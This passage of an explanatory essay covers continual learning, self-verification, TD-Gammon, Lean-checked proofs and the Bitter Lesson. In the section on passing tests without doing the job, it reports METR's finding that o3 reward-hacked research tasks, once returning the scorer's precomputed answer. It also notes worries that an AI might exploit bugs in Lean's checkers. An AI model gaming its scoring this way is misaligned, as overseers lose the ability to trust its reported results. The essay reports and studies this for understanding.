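Weng suggested borrowing tests from child psychology. In one test for two-year-olds, an examiner puts a black block in a stall marked black, then tries to get the child to put the red block in the red stall. The child passes by placing the other four colours correctly in any one trial, no matter how much help came before. Nobody states the task, so the child has to work out what the examiner wants. Chollet's test, a set of visual puzzles called ARC, also leaves the rule unstated. But tests for people can mislead when given to machines because, as Ernest Davis points out in writing for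 the OECD, their designers assume that everyone tested shares the basic features of human intelligence.

### A language-model agent on Weng's five properties

Weng and colleagues gave traditional programs a "no" on all five properties and developmental programs a "yes". A current language-model agent falls in between.

| Property | Language-model agent |
|---|---|
| Not specific to a task | Yes |
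| Tasks unknown to the programmers | Mostly, though developers also train for the kinds of work they expect |
| Generates its own representations | Yes, in training, and temporarily while it works on a task |
| Learns while in use | Disputed |
| Open-ended learning | Partly, as far as it can build on saved notes |

The dispute is over what counts as learning. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, a 2026 podcast with Sutton and his former student Khurram Javed, Sutton again objects that a language model's parameters, or weights, stay fixed in use. The interviewer, Sonya Huang, replies that language models remember things about her. An agent can use any text in its current input and save notes for later. These notes are part of the harness, which consists of the prompts, tools, memory and control code that people put around a language model to make it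 act as an agent. Huang suggests that the weights could hold the skills everyone needs, while the notes hold information specific to one user.

Javed agreed that some knowledge can live outside the weights but thought a learner must also be able to revise the weights. He gave the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they relearn how by watching their feet. This means replacing knowledge that their brains relied on for decades but that is no longer true. As an exception in the AI industry, Javed mentioned the company Cursor, which updates the weights of its code-completion model using data from many customers at once. But a customer who wants to teach the model something specific has to compete with everyone else's data.

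Researchers have begun to measure how much agents learn on the job. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tests them on realistic professional tasks, each with five levels that build on one another. An agent must pass each level to reach the next. Across 17 harness-model combinations, feedback and a chance to revise raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points. The best system passed 47.7% of levels and finished all five in 23.3% of tasks.

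An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each level it reached would clear about 46% of levels and finish all five 24% of the time. The best system's results are very close to this, so they show no obvious improvement from one level to the next. But the later levels may be harder, which would hide an improvement.

*Continual Learning Bench* (2026) addresses another problem with such tests: a stronger model may score higher without learning anything during the test. Its tasks share a hidden regularity that isn't part of any general skill, so an agent has to discover it from experience. According to *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026), the tasks range from software engineering to forecasting epidemics.

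### Why new learning can erase old learning

Developers could let a model's weights change during use, but a naive version of this damages what the model has already learned. For example, a tiny model might estimate how many minutes it takes to wash a pan as a for any pan, plus b if the pan is burnt. Training on ordinary pans has set a to 1 and left b at 0. The model then gets a burnt pan that takes three minutes, two more than it estimated. Because both numbers contributed to the estimate, ordinary training raises each by one, to a = 2 and b = 1. The model is now right about burnt pans, but its estimate for an ordinary pan has gone from one minute to two.

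In a large network, most of what the system knows depends on shared parameters, so learning one new thing can damage much of what it learned before. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Developers usually avoid it by training on large batches that mix many kinds of examples, but a single robot gets its experience as one continuous stream. SAIL's program kept its experience in separate clusters. Weng and Zhang cited memory loss as one reason an earlier neural network for steering vehicles would struggle indoors.

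Sutton calls catastrophic forgetting "totally curable". The first part of the cure is to give every weight its own step size, which determines how far the weight moves in response to an error. If weight a has a tiny step size, weight b changes to correct nearly all of the error and ends up close to 2. The model is then right about both kinds of pan. Nobody could set billions of step sizes by hand, so the network has to learn them too.

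A second problem is that networks that train for a long time can lose their ability to learn anything new. Standard training starts from random weights, and the variety they provide gradually declines. Sutton and colleagues' remedy, continual backprop, keeps adding units with random weights, and ordinary training then determines which ones are useful. Javed thinks both ideas could work for language models, but developers would have to train a new model from scratch, because the network needs to learn how to learn along with everything else.

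### The big world and OaK

A model that already knew everything it would ever need wouldn't have to learn while in use. Sutton and Javed think no such model is possible because of the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. This is partly because the world contains other agents, whose minds are as complicated as the agent's own. Any agent must therefore rely on a rough approximation of the world, and it does best to keep fitting that approximation to the part of the world it is in.

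*The World Is Bigger!* presents a mathematical setting in which an agent remains limited however large developers make it, because the agent is itself part of its environment. But the hypothesis shows only that something has to keep changing, not whether it must be the weights or whether good notes and a newly trained model every few months would be enough. Sutton and Javed object that retraining relies on people to notice what is wrong. When Huang pointed out that self-driving companies train successfully in simulators, Javed replied that engineers have to keep correcting the simulator whenever it turns out to differ from the road.

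Sutton's proposed design for an agent that would do this itself is OaK, short for "options and knowledge". An option is a way of behaving together with a condition for stopping, such as pulling a handle until the drawer is open. In *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk, Sutton requires every component of the agent to keep learning. MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science laboratory, lists the five steps by which the agent would form new concepts. For a kitchen robot, they might go like this:

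1. The robot creates a new feature, for instance whether a drawer is open.
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. It learns to solve the problem, which gives it an option for opening drawers.
4. It learns to predict what happens when it uses the option, for example that it will then see spoons.
5. It uses this prediction in planning, so that when somebody asks for a spoon it opens the drawer first.

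The robot can build further features on these without a programmer telling it about drawers. Sutton compares the process to a baby trying out what it can do with a toy or a piece of string. The agent would also have to keep its growing knowledge correct, so Sutton's demand that an AI verify its own knowledge applies here.

So far OaK is mostly a plan. The Tech's *Richard Sutton talks vision for superintelligence in Dertouzos Lecture on May 13* (2026) reports that Sutton told an MIT audience that the design depends on reliable continual learning, which researchers have needed for 40 years. "We don't have it yet," he said, and gave this as the main reason he couldn't show large-scale examples. He still thought the core of an intelligent agent might fit into about five pages of code.

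Two months later Sutton and Javed left Keen Technologies, John Carmack's AI company, to found Oak Lab. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, quotes Sutton's view that current deep-learning methods are "weak and inefficient" and need "fundamentally new ideas". According to *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (2026), Oak Lab says its algorithms learn without storing or replaying data, and its long-term goal is a trillion-parameter agent that runs on 20 watts. Javed says this is impossible with today's hardware, since just keeping that many parameters in memory would probably take more than 20 watts, but he thinks it could be feasible in five to ten years.

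### Many specialists instead of one learner

Perhaps no single machine has to learn every job. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by Eric Drexler, then a researcher at Oxford, describes Comprehensive AI Services, in which many specialised systems each provide a service and together cover everything people want done. One of these services is developing new services. When a new job comes up, the system as a whole produces a specialist for it, so it is general even though none of its parts needs to be.

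Drexler also questions whether the system that learns has to be the one that does the work. We call children intelligent because they can learn, and experts intelligent because of what they can already do. Human experts had to learn their skills themselves, but software developers can run the learning process separately and then deliver a finished product that no longer changes. Today's language models work much like this, and Drexler would not consider it a defect.

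Wang had anticipated part of this argument by comparing hands with tools. For any problem, somebody can make a tool that works better than bare hands, but a bundle of tools can't replace the hands. Wang wanted a general core that chooses a tool, applies it, checks the result, and deals with the problem directly if no tool fits. Nilsson's *Eye on the Prize* (1995) had similarly forecast that generally competent programs would use specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

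That forecast has come true. Language-model agents run calculators, search engines and other people's software, and they can write a small program when the one they need doesn't exist. Drexler could accept this too by counting the agent as one more service. The remaining disagreement is about what happens when a household robot is given a job nobody prepared it for. The system has to detect that no existing service fits, determine what the owner wants and produce a new service. If that takes minutes and needs no engineers, the owner will hardly be able to tell the robot from one that learns. But the service that develops new services is itself a program whose programmers didn't know the tasks, so Weng's problem remains in that part of Drexler's proposal.

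### Why the child machines stayed small

Developmental robotics produced machines like SAIL, while the systems that became broadly capable learned mostly from text and images that people had already made. The amount of available experience is probably the main reason, though nobody has run an experiment to test this. SAIL took in about ten images a second. Large language models are trained on more than ten trillion word fragments, which would take over 30,000 years to take in at ten a second. An image contains far more data than a word fragment, but successive images of a corridor are nearly identical. Text also covers subjects a robot wouldn't encounter in a corridor, such as law, cooking and medicine. Sammut remarked in 2013 that Turing couldn't have foreseen the internet, and that so much data suggested a way of building intelligence very different from educating a child. This comparison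 doesn't settle whether all that human writing counts as built-in knowledge.

Incentives also favored task-specific programming. Wang observed that the most efficient solution to a given problem is almost always specific to that problem. A general learner that is still early in its learning therefore performs worse than a specialized program on nearly every task, and its developers have little to sell until it has learned more. Nilsson noted in 2008 slides that people were using AI's tools in fields from genomics to business, but that little work was going into human-level AI. Systems that learn in use also needed a solution to catastrophic forgetting, which developers can largely avoid by training a model once and then freezing it.

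None of this refutes the argument that writing a general learning program is simpler than describing the world. Language models are good evidence for it, since very little code is needed to train them to do a wide range of things. Weng and colleagues had assumed that their five properties could only be achieved together, by raising a robot in real time, but the first three turned out to be achievable without a robot or that kind of training. Roboticists now take advantage of this in models like π0.

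## Machines that check and correct their own knowledge

SAIL's teachers couldn't edit its knowledge, but they still had to notice when it was wrong and press the "bad" button. A machine that learned a thousand jobs this way would need people to watch it do every one. Under Sutton's verification principle, which addresses this problem, an AI can build up knowledge and keep it correct only as far as it can check that knowledge itself.

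In *Verification, The Key to AI*, Sutton argues from this principle that systems maintained by people are limited. If a system can't detect its own errors, people have to, so it will stay brittle and can't grow beyond what they can monitor. Sutton summed this up as "Never program anything bigger than your head".

Digital expanded XCON beyond what one person could keep track of by dividing its rules among specialists, so the limit seems to be the work of maintaining knowledge, which grows with the amount. A machine may also detect an error without being able to fix it. A robot that bumps into a wall has evidence that some of its knowledge is wrong, but the collision doesn't show which of its stored images misled it. Sutton claimed only that an AI able to assess itself may be able to correct its errors too.

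### Stating a fact and checking it

A fact is often much shorter than the procedure for checking it. In *Verification*, written a day earlier, Sutton gives the example of getting to the lunchroom by going down one floor. A planner can use this fact as it stands, but a robot needs routines for finding the stairs, opening doors, coping with a closed stairway and recognising the lunchroom to check it.

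The robot also needs a separate test of whether it has arrived. Sutton thought most robots of the time had the routines but not the tests. Such a robot might classify part of a wall as a doorway, fail to get through it, and make the same mistake the next day unless a person stepped in. A robot with a visual chair detector relies on people to tell it which objects are chairs. But if it can try to sit down and measure whether that worked, it can improve its detector on its own.

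By that test, though, a sturdy crate is a chair. This is fine if the robot only needs to sit, but not if its owner has asked it to put out chairs for dinner guests. Sutton accepted that the machine's concepts might differ from people's, but if a machine works for people, somebody has to choose tests that match what those people mean.

### From Deep Blue to TD-Gammon

Some programs already checked part of their knowledge. Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, checked its moves by search, examining up to 200 million positions a second. If a move wins a pawn, a rule in favour of winning material would recommend it. But a search program tries the opponent's replies and rejects the move if one of them captures the queen, even though nobody wrote a rule about that position.

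Deep Blue usually couldn't search to the end of the game, so it had to score the positions where the search stopped. The score combined about 8,000 patterns, such as a rook on a file with no enemy pawn, and people chose most of the patterns and their values by hand. Before the 1997 match, the team ran an automatic tuning tool on the values for pawns that shelter the king, found that the hand-set values were systematically too low, and raised them. Deep Blue's search couldn't reveal this mistake, however many positions it covered, because it took the values as given.

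The backgammon program TD-Gammon also corrected its scoring. Tesauro (1995) explains in *Temporal Difference Learning and TD-Gammon* that the dice make deep search impractical in backgammon. There are 21 possible rolls and about 20 legal moves for each, or about 420 continuations per turn, compared with 30 to 40 in chess. Looking three turns ahead means considering about 74 million positions, while in chess it means about 43,000. A backgammon program therefore depends heavily on how well it judges a position.

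TD-Gammon learned backgammon by playing against itself, whereas Tesauro's previous program, Neurogammon, learned to judge positions from recorded expert games. TD-Gammon's neural network estimated the likely result from each position, and the program picked the move with the best estimate. The network's weights were random at first, so early games could last for thousands of moves. The program learned basic tactics within a few thousand games. After 200,000 games, a version that received only the positions of the pieces played about as well as Neurogammon.

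Tesauro then added Neurogammon's hand-designed features, and the resulting program played better than any earlier one. Version 1.0 lost to top players by about a quarter of a point per game over 51 games. Version 2.1 lost a 40-game session against the former world champion Bill Robertie by a single point. The later versions also searched further ahead, so not all of this improvement came from learning.

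TD-Gammon learned from results, so it could also depart from expert opinion. Backgammon experts had recently abandoned several beliefs that nearly all once held, and a program that imitated experts would have copied their mistakes. Robertie thought TD-Gammon had found some new strategies that were better than the usual ones.

Backgammon may suit this method unusually well, since the dice push a program into varied positions, and even random play eventually produces a winner. Some researchers later gave the game more credit than the learning method. But learned scoring also worked in Othello. In 1997 the program Logistello, which used machine learning to tune all the parts that chose its moves, beat the human world champion 6–0 on an ordinary PC.

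Sutton distinguishes several levels at which a program might check itself. Deep Blue and TD-Gammon compare as follows.

| Knowledge | What corrects it in Deep Blue | What corrects it in TD-Gammon |
|---|---|---|
| Which move to play | Deep search | A short search |
| How good a position is | People | Results of games |
| What each move does | People | People |
| What counts as winning | People | People |

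Programmers can easily specify the effects of moves in a board game correctly, but it is much harder to do this for actions outside games. For example, it is hard to specify whether Leslie will be there if Sutton takes a bagel to Leslie's office. The planners described earlier need the effects of actions in their domain files, such as that driving a truck from Paris to London leaves it in London. If the road is closed, the plan fails, and the planner cannot correct the file. Sutton thought predictions about the effects of actions might make up most of a system's knowledge.

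### One correction in numbers

TD-Gammon's learning method is called temporal-difference learning, and Sutton developed it. The program moves each estimate a little towards the one that comes after it. Sutton and Andrew Barto give the simplest version in a textbook chapter, *Temporal-Difference Learning*:

new V(A) = V(A) + α × [R + γ × V(B) − V(A)]

V(A) is the estimate for the current position, and V(B) is the estimate for the next one. R is any reward the program receives in between, and the discount γ makes later rewards count for less. The step size α determines how far each update moves V(A).

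Suppose the program estimates its chance of winning at 0.5 in position A and, one move later, at 0.8 in position B. There is no reward yet and no discounting, so R = 0 and γ = 1. With a step size of 0.1, the new estimate for A is

0.5 + 0.1 × (0 + 0.8 − 0.5) = 0.53.

The program has checked this estimate only against another of its own, and both may be wrong. If the true chance of winning from A is 0.4, the update made the estimate worse.

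At the end of the game, the program checks its last estimate against the actual result, 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, instead of against another estimate. If B is the last position before the end and the program wins, it raises its estimate for B to 0.8 + 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.82. If it loses, it lowers the estimate to 0.72. The next time the program passes from A to B, it moves its estimate for A towards the corrected value for B.

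Over many games, the estimate V for B settles around p, the fraction of games the program wins from B. The average rise and fall cancel out when p × (1 − V) = (1 − p) × V, which gives V = p. Because TD-Gammon practised only against itself, p is the frequency of winning against an opponent that plays the way TD-Gammon does.

A learner that learns from its next estimate doesn't have to wait for the final outcome. The textbook compares it to a driver who expects a 30-minute trip home, is still in a traffic jam after 25 minutes, and can raise the estimate right away. Tesauro's program also passed part of each error back to earlier positions. If half of it went back one step, the estimate for the position before A would rise by 0.015 when the estimate for A rises by 0.03.

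### Answers a program can mark

Developers of language models now train them with outside checks too. They give a model a maths problem with a known answer, let it write several solutions, and have a program compare each final answer with the known one. For programming tasks, the program runs tests on the model's code instead.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem and two are correct. If a correct attempt earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, the average reward is 0.25. A common training method compares each attempt's reward with this average. It makes the correct attempts more likely, because they score 0.75 above the average, and the wrong ones less likely, because they score 0.25 below it. If all eight attempts are correct or all are wrong, every reward equals the average, so the model learns nothing from that problem.

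The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that training of this kind raised one model's score on an American high-school mathematics competition from about 16% to 71%, without anyone writing out the reasoning for it to copy.

The answer key makes checking easy. The essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* describes this as doing some of the work in advance, since a program can mark any number of attempts once people have prepared the key. But the key covers only the final answer, so a solution with two errors that cancel out earns the full reward.

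### Proofs nobody has read

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes a formal proof as one that has been exhaustively checked against the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In the proof checker Lean, a person or an AI writes both the statement of a theorem and its proof as code. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if every step follows the rules.

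On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which he made with the company's model Claude. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the proof consists of about 17 million lines of Lean code and that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Reading that many pages at ten a day would take 68 years.

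Other people confirmed the proof within about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved the intended statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

Three days after Alpöge's release, Anthropic and OpenAI each released an AI-written proof of another old conjecture, VP ≠ VNP, with a version for Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* that the conjecture concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate the permanent grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

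The Riemann proof is far too large for anyone to keep in mind all at once, yet mathematicians can rely on it. This is good evidence for Sutton's idea that reliable checking lets a system grow beyond what people can monitor. It doesn't show that the system can work without people, since Torres cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude for months.

People also had to make sure that Lean was checking the right statement. For the Riemann hypothesis, experts had already vetted the statement in Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics. Checking a statement is much less work than reading the proof, but people can still miss mistakes. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives an example using Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for positive whole numbers when n is at least 3. A Lean version that looks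 correct but also allows zero is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

Lean would reject any proof of that version, so someone would probably notice the mistake. The opposite mistake, writing conditions that no numbers can meet, is more dangerous because the statement would then be trivially true and Lean would accept a worthless proof of it.

Some statements are too long to check at a glance. The company Axiom has an AI-written Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 crucial lines of definitions. Buzzard writes on Xena that he had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the most exotic of these groups carefully.

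Even a correct statement may not be the one readers have in mind. OpenAI released 290 results with Lean code in October 2026, and for about 38 of them the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a reader could easily assume so. Torres also summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which found that the Lean proof accompanying one of OpenAI's results on fluid flow doesn't correspond to the written proof. A successful check of the code therefore doesn't guarantee that the written argument is right.

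### Passing the test without doing the job

Mismatches like these can be ordinary mistakes or unfinished work. Learning systems can have a further problem, because training strengthens any behavior that scores well, even if people didn't want it. Researchers use the term "reward hacking" for cases where a system gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measured how often OpenAI's model o3 cheated and published the results in June 2025. On one set of AI research tasks, o3 cheated in 39 of 128 attempts, or about 30%. In one task, it was supposed to make a program run faster. Instead, it found the correct answer the scoring program had already computed, and returned that.

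On a broader set of tasks, METR found cheating in only 8 of 1,087 attempts. METR suggested that the rate was much higher on the research tasks because o3 could see the whole scoring program there. Newer models have replaced o3, so these rates may no longer be typical. But hiding the scoring program doesn't remove its flaws, and a learner can still find them by trial and error.

### Jobs without a cheap check

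TD-Gammon could play 200,000 games because a game inside a computer takes very little time. A household robot that needed ten minutes per attempt would have to work non-stop for almost four years to make as many attempts, and it would probably break many household objects. A simulator is faster, but someone has to check that it is accurate.

For other jobs, the result takes a long time to appear. *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law* gives the example of a diet of only bison and broccoli. Anybody can propose this diet in a sentence, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years. Checking all the facts in an essay can also take longer than writing it.

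When a model judges its own work, the misunderstanding behind a mistake can also affect the review. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4 to review its answers to school maths problems without outside feedback. Its accuracy dropped from 95.5% to 91.5%, so it must have spoiled more answers than it corrected.

Models have become far better at maths since then, and reviewing their own work can help when a mistake is easier to spot than to avoid. But the review is more trustworthy if it uses new information, such as the result of running the code. Without the results of finished games, TD-Gammon's estimates would likewise have been worthless as checks on one another.

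### How much patching a test needs

Self-checking moves much of the human work from writing behaviour to writing tests. This can save a lot of effort, because one test may cover problems that nobody foresaw. For the Texas team's garbage chore, a test could check whether the bag has reached the collection point. A robot that learned from this test would get no reward when the hanging bag blocked its laser, even if no engineer had foreseen this.

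The robot could also pass the test by dragging the bag across the carpet until it tore. The team would then add a condition about the carpet, and later perhaps one about the furniture, much as McDermott added rules to R1 for special cases. They might also get less warning than McDermott did, because Digital's factories filed problem reports when R1 made mistakes, whereas a learner that exploits a flaw in its test gets a higher score.

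Lean has needed patches too. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) recounts that AI models became very good at finding bugs in 2026, and that the number of bugs people found in Lean's kernel and other checkers briefly spiked. Some worried that an AI might exploit such a bug instead of writing a real proof. Breitner, who works on Lean, hadn't seen an agent try this without being asked to.

The Lean community responded partly by encouraging people to write more checkers, and there are now 36. A false proof would then have to get past several programs that are unlikely to share a bug. Breitner also built a checker, con-leche, which comes with a formal proof that it can never accept a false proof, assuming the standard axioms of set theory. This formal proof could largely end the need to patch the checker, because the rules of logic don't change from one theorem to the next.

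People have to get the definitions right in each new area of mathematics, so the statements need continuing work. In *How to Formalize All of Mathematics*, Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues (2026) are generally optimistic about AI but worry about calls to formalise everything as fast as possible. They think doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage.

People can stop patching a test if one short, stable criterion covers every case, such as who won a game or whether a proof is valid. Housework has no such criterion, because what counts as a good job depends on the owner and can change from week to week. People will probably have to keep revising tests for household robots, though less often than they would have to revise rules for every movement.

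## How much human knowledge a learner needs built in

A learner needs something to start from, as well as checks to find its errors. TD-Gammon played better after Tesauro gave it Neurogammon's hand-designed features, which suggests that people should build in whatever they know. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) drew the opposite conclusion from 70 years of AI research, arguing that general methods that use computation are the most effective in the end, "and by a large margin".

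### What the argument needs

Sutton's argument starts from the cost of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. Researchers usually work as if the amount available to them were fixed. With fixed computation, adding human knowledge of the domain is one of the few ways to improve a program. But over a slightly longer period than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and a method's ability to use it matters most. Sutton names two kinds of method with this ability, search and learning.

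Suppose hand-written knowledge helps a program as much as ten times the computing power would, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years. A general program then needs between six and seven years to reach the level at which the program with built-in knowledge started, which is too late for a three-year project. But the program with built-in knowledge can run on the new hardware too. If its advantage stays tenfold, it will still be ahead in sixty years. Sutton's conclusion therefore requires both that computation gets cheaper and that the built-in knowledge becomes less useful or starts to hinder the program.

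Sutton argues that building in human knowledge can hold back progress because it takes time away from general methods, researchers become attached to their approach, and the added knowledge complicates programs in ways that make them harder to scale up. He grants that knowledge and computation "need not run counter to each other", but says that in practice they tend to. His evidence is a pattern in the field's history. Researchers build in knowledge, it helps for a while, progress levels off, and the breakthrough comes from people who scaled up search and learning instead.

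There is at least one measured exception. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites work by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh on neural networks that predict the forces between atoms. Rotating a molecule rotates these forces but doesn't otherwise change them. Networks with this kind of symmetry built in kept their advantage over networks without it as scale grew. Built-in knowledge can apparently keep helping at larger scales if it is exactly right.

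This also counts against a second thesis in Sutton's essay. Sutton thinks the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so people should build in only methods for discovering ideas about space, objects, other agents or symmetries, rather than the ideas themselves.

### Go with and without human games

The board game Go provides the closest thing to an experiment on this question. In March 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, 4–1. AlphaGo had learned partly from the games of human experts, and its programmers had also given it hand-made Go features. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, used neither. In *AlphaGo Zero*, Silver and Hassabis (2017) gave a practical reason to do without human knowledge, which may be too expensive, too unreliable or unavailable for some problems.

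*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a program that uses a single neural network. The network takes in the current and recent positions of the stones and outputs a probability for each possible move and an estimate of who will win. A tree search uses both outputs to explore promising moves and the replies to them. It gets the network's estimate for each new position and updates its scores for the moves that led there. After 1,600 of these simulations, which take about 0.4 seconds, the program plays a move that the search visited often.

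Training uses the results of the search to improve the network's predictions. Suppose the network gives a move a probability of 10%, but the search keeps finding good positions after that move and uses 40% of its simulations to explore it. Training then shifts the network's probability towards 40%. It also shifts the network's estimates of the winner towards the actual result of the game. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

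AlphaGo Zero started with random moves and played 4.9 million games against itself in three days. After 36 hours, it had overtaken the version that beat Lee Sedol. It later won a match against that version 100–0, using 4 of Google's AI chips while the older version used 48. But this score exaggerates the effect of dropping human knowledge, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that a newer type of network added over 600 points on the Elo scale, and that merging two networks into one added about 600 more. Elo rates players by their results, and a player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

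AlphaGo Master was a fairer opponent for AlphaGo Zero because it had the same network design, search and learning method. Unlike Zero, it started from human games and used the hand-made features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online, but a larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, beat it 89–11. Because Master differed from Zero in both ways, the match doesn't show whether the human games or the features made it weaker.

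The team also trained a network with AlphaGo Zero's structure to predict the moves in a database of human games. It picked the human's move about 60% of the time, more often than earlier programs or AlphaGo Zero did. Yet AlphaGo Zero was beating it within 24 hours of training, because predicting an expert's move is a different skill from finding the best one. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered many of the corner sequences that professionals play, but later preferred variants that nobody had known. It didn't learn "ladders", a way of capturing stones that human beginners learn early, until late in its training.

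### What stayed in the program

DeepMind said that AlphaGo Zero started "tabula rasa", as a blank slate. Gary Marcus, then a psychologist at New York University, disputed this in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (2018). He treats a mind as the product of its experience and its built-in algorithms, knowledge and formats for representing things. A true blank slate would get almost everything from experience. AlphaGo Zero started with the rules of Go, a network laid out to match the board, and a tree search that people had written. Its designers also built in the fact that a Go position keeps its meaning when the board is rotated or reflected. They chose to leave this out for chess, where it isn't true.

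Tree search made AlphaGo Zero much stronger. The program had an Elo rating of 5,185 with the search and 3,055 when it just played the move its network gave the highest probability. By the usual Elo formula, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program.

DeepMind answered much of Marcus's criticism by taking out more.

| Program | Human games | Hand-made features | Board symmetries | Rules used in the search | Tree search |
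|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaGo Zero | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| MuZero | No | No | No | No, it learns them | Yes |

AlphaZero learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi with one algorithm. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, notes that AlphaZero slightly outperformed AlphaGo Zero even though it made no use of Go's symmetries. AlphaZero was also stronger at chess than Stockfish, a leading conventional program. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero searched 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million. AlphaZero's learned judgment made up for this nearly 900-fold difference, although the learning took a great deal of computation.

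MuZero also did without the rules when it planned ahead. *Search in Imperfect Information Games* (2021) explains that it learns them while playing against itself and then searches using only what it has learned. According to *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2019), it matched AlphaZero at all three board games and set a record on 57 Atari video games. MuZero handled both kinds of game with less built in than AlphaZero had, although Marcus had expected that DeepMind would need a broader set of built-in machinery to do so.

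The tree search stayed, though, and each game needed its own training run. Marcus also warned that machinery that is enough for two-player games with no hidden information may not be enough for other problems. That warning still holds, and we can't infer from success at Go how much a household robot needs built in. Marcus proposed ten things that might have to be built in, including objects, places, cause and effect, and cost-benefit analysis. In a 2017 debate, the deep-learning pioneer Yann LeCun said that none of the ten had to be built in. Marcus conceded that the case for adding such knowledge was weaker than the case against DeepMind's description, because nobody had searched systematically for the kinds that help across many problems.

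### Speech and vision

Sutton's other cases are less clear-cut than Go because many things changed at once. In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some teams programmed in knowledge of words, the human vocal tract and phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language). Others used a statistical method called the hidden Markov model. This model treats speech as a chain of hidden states, each of which produces certain sounds with certain probabilities, and works out which chain most likely produced a recording. Sutton writes that the statistical methods won.

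Hidden Markov models also had plenty built in. They assume that each state depends only on the one before it, which isn't true of speech, and engineers still supplied pronunciation dictionaries. Lake, Ullman and colleagues (2016) recount in *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* that these models led the field from the late 1980s, and that researchers then replaced them piece by piece with neural networks until the leading systems were entirely neural. This fits Sutton's account well, because hidden Markov models had outperformed systems built on linguists' knowledge, and their own built-in assumptions were later replaced by learning too.

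In computer vision, early programs searched images for edges, for simple shapes such as cylinders, or for hand-designed features. Neural networks that learned their own features did much better. Sutton acknowledges that these networks kept one important human idea, convolution, which applies the same small filter at every position in the image. Such a network doesn't have to learn separately what a cup looks like in the left and right halves of a picture.

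This saves a huge number of parameters. For a 240 by 320 image, a layer that connects every point to every point of an equally large output has 76,800 × 76,800 weights, or about 5.9 billion. A 3 by 3 convolutional filter has nine. In *A Better Lesson*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks's first objection to Sutton was that people designed convolution. He thought that making a network learn the same thing from data would be pedantic and would take many times more computation.

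A year later, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google tried something close to that. They cut images into patches and fed them to a transformer, a type of network designed for text, which had to learn mostly from training how the patches relate. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. In this case, the knowledge built into convolutional networks substituted for data, and researchers could drop it once they had enough images.

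### Why no learner can start blank

The transformer has assumptions built in too, and there is a mathematical reason every learner needs them. David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorem, published in 1996, applies to learners that give yes-or-no answers about cases they haven't seen. Averaged over every possible set of correct answers, any such learner is right exactly half the time.

Suppose a robot has to decide which objects go in the dishwasher. It detects whether an object is dirty, whether it is plastic and whether it has a handle, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 kinds of object. The robot has seen six of them and knows the answers. The two unseen kinds have four possible pairs of correct answers, and the robot can score as follows.

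| Correct answers | Learner that predicts yes, yes | Learner that predicts yes, no |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| Yes, no | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| No, yes | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| No, no | 0 of 2 | 1 of 2 |
| **Average** | **1 of 2** | **1 of 2** |

The other two predictions, "no, yes" and "no, no", also average one half. How the learner used the six objects it saw does not change this average. Even if every dirty object went into the dishwasher and every clean one stayed out, a learner that extends this pattern to the last two kinds does no better on average than one that predicts that the pattern will break.

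Marcus cites the no free lunch theorem as proof that a learner needs built-in algorithms, and this does follow. Others go further and conclude that each problem needs its own specially designed learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, reply that this conclusion depends on giving all possible answers equal weight, which makes the data random, and real data are far from random.

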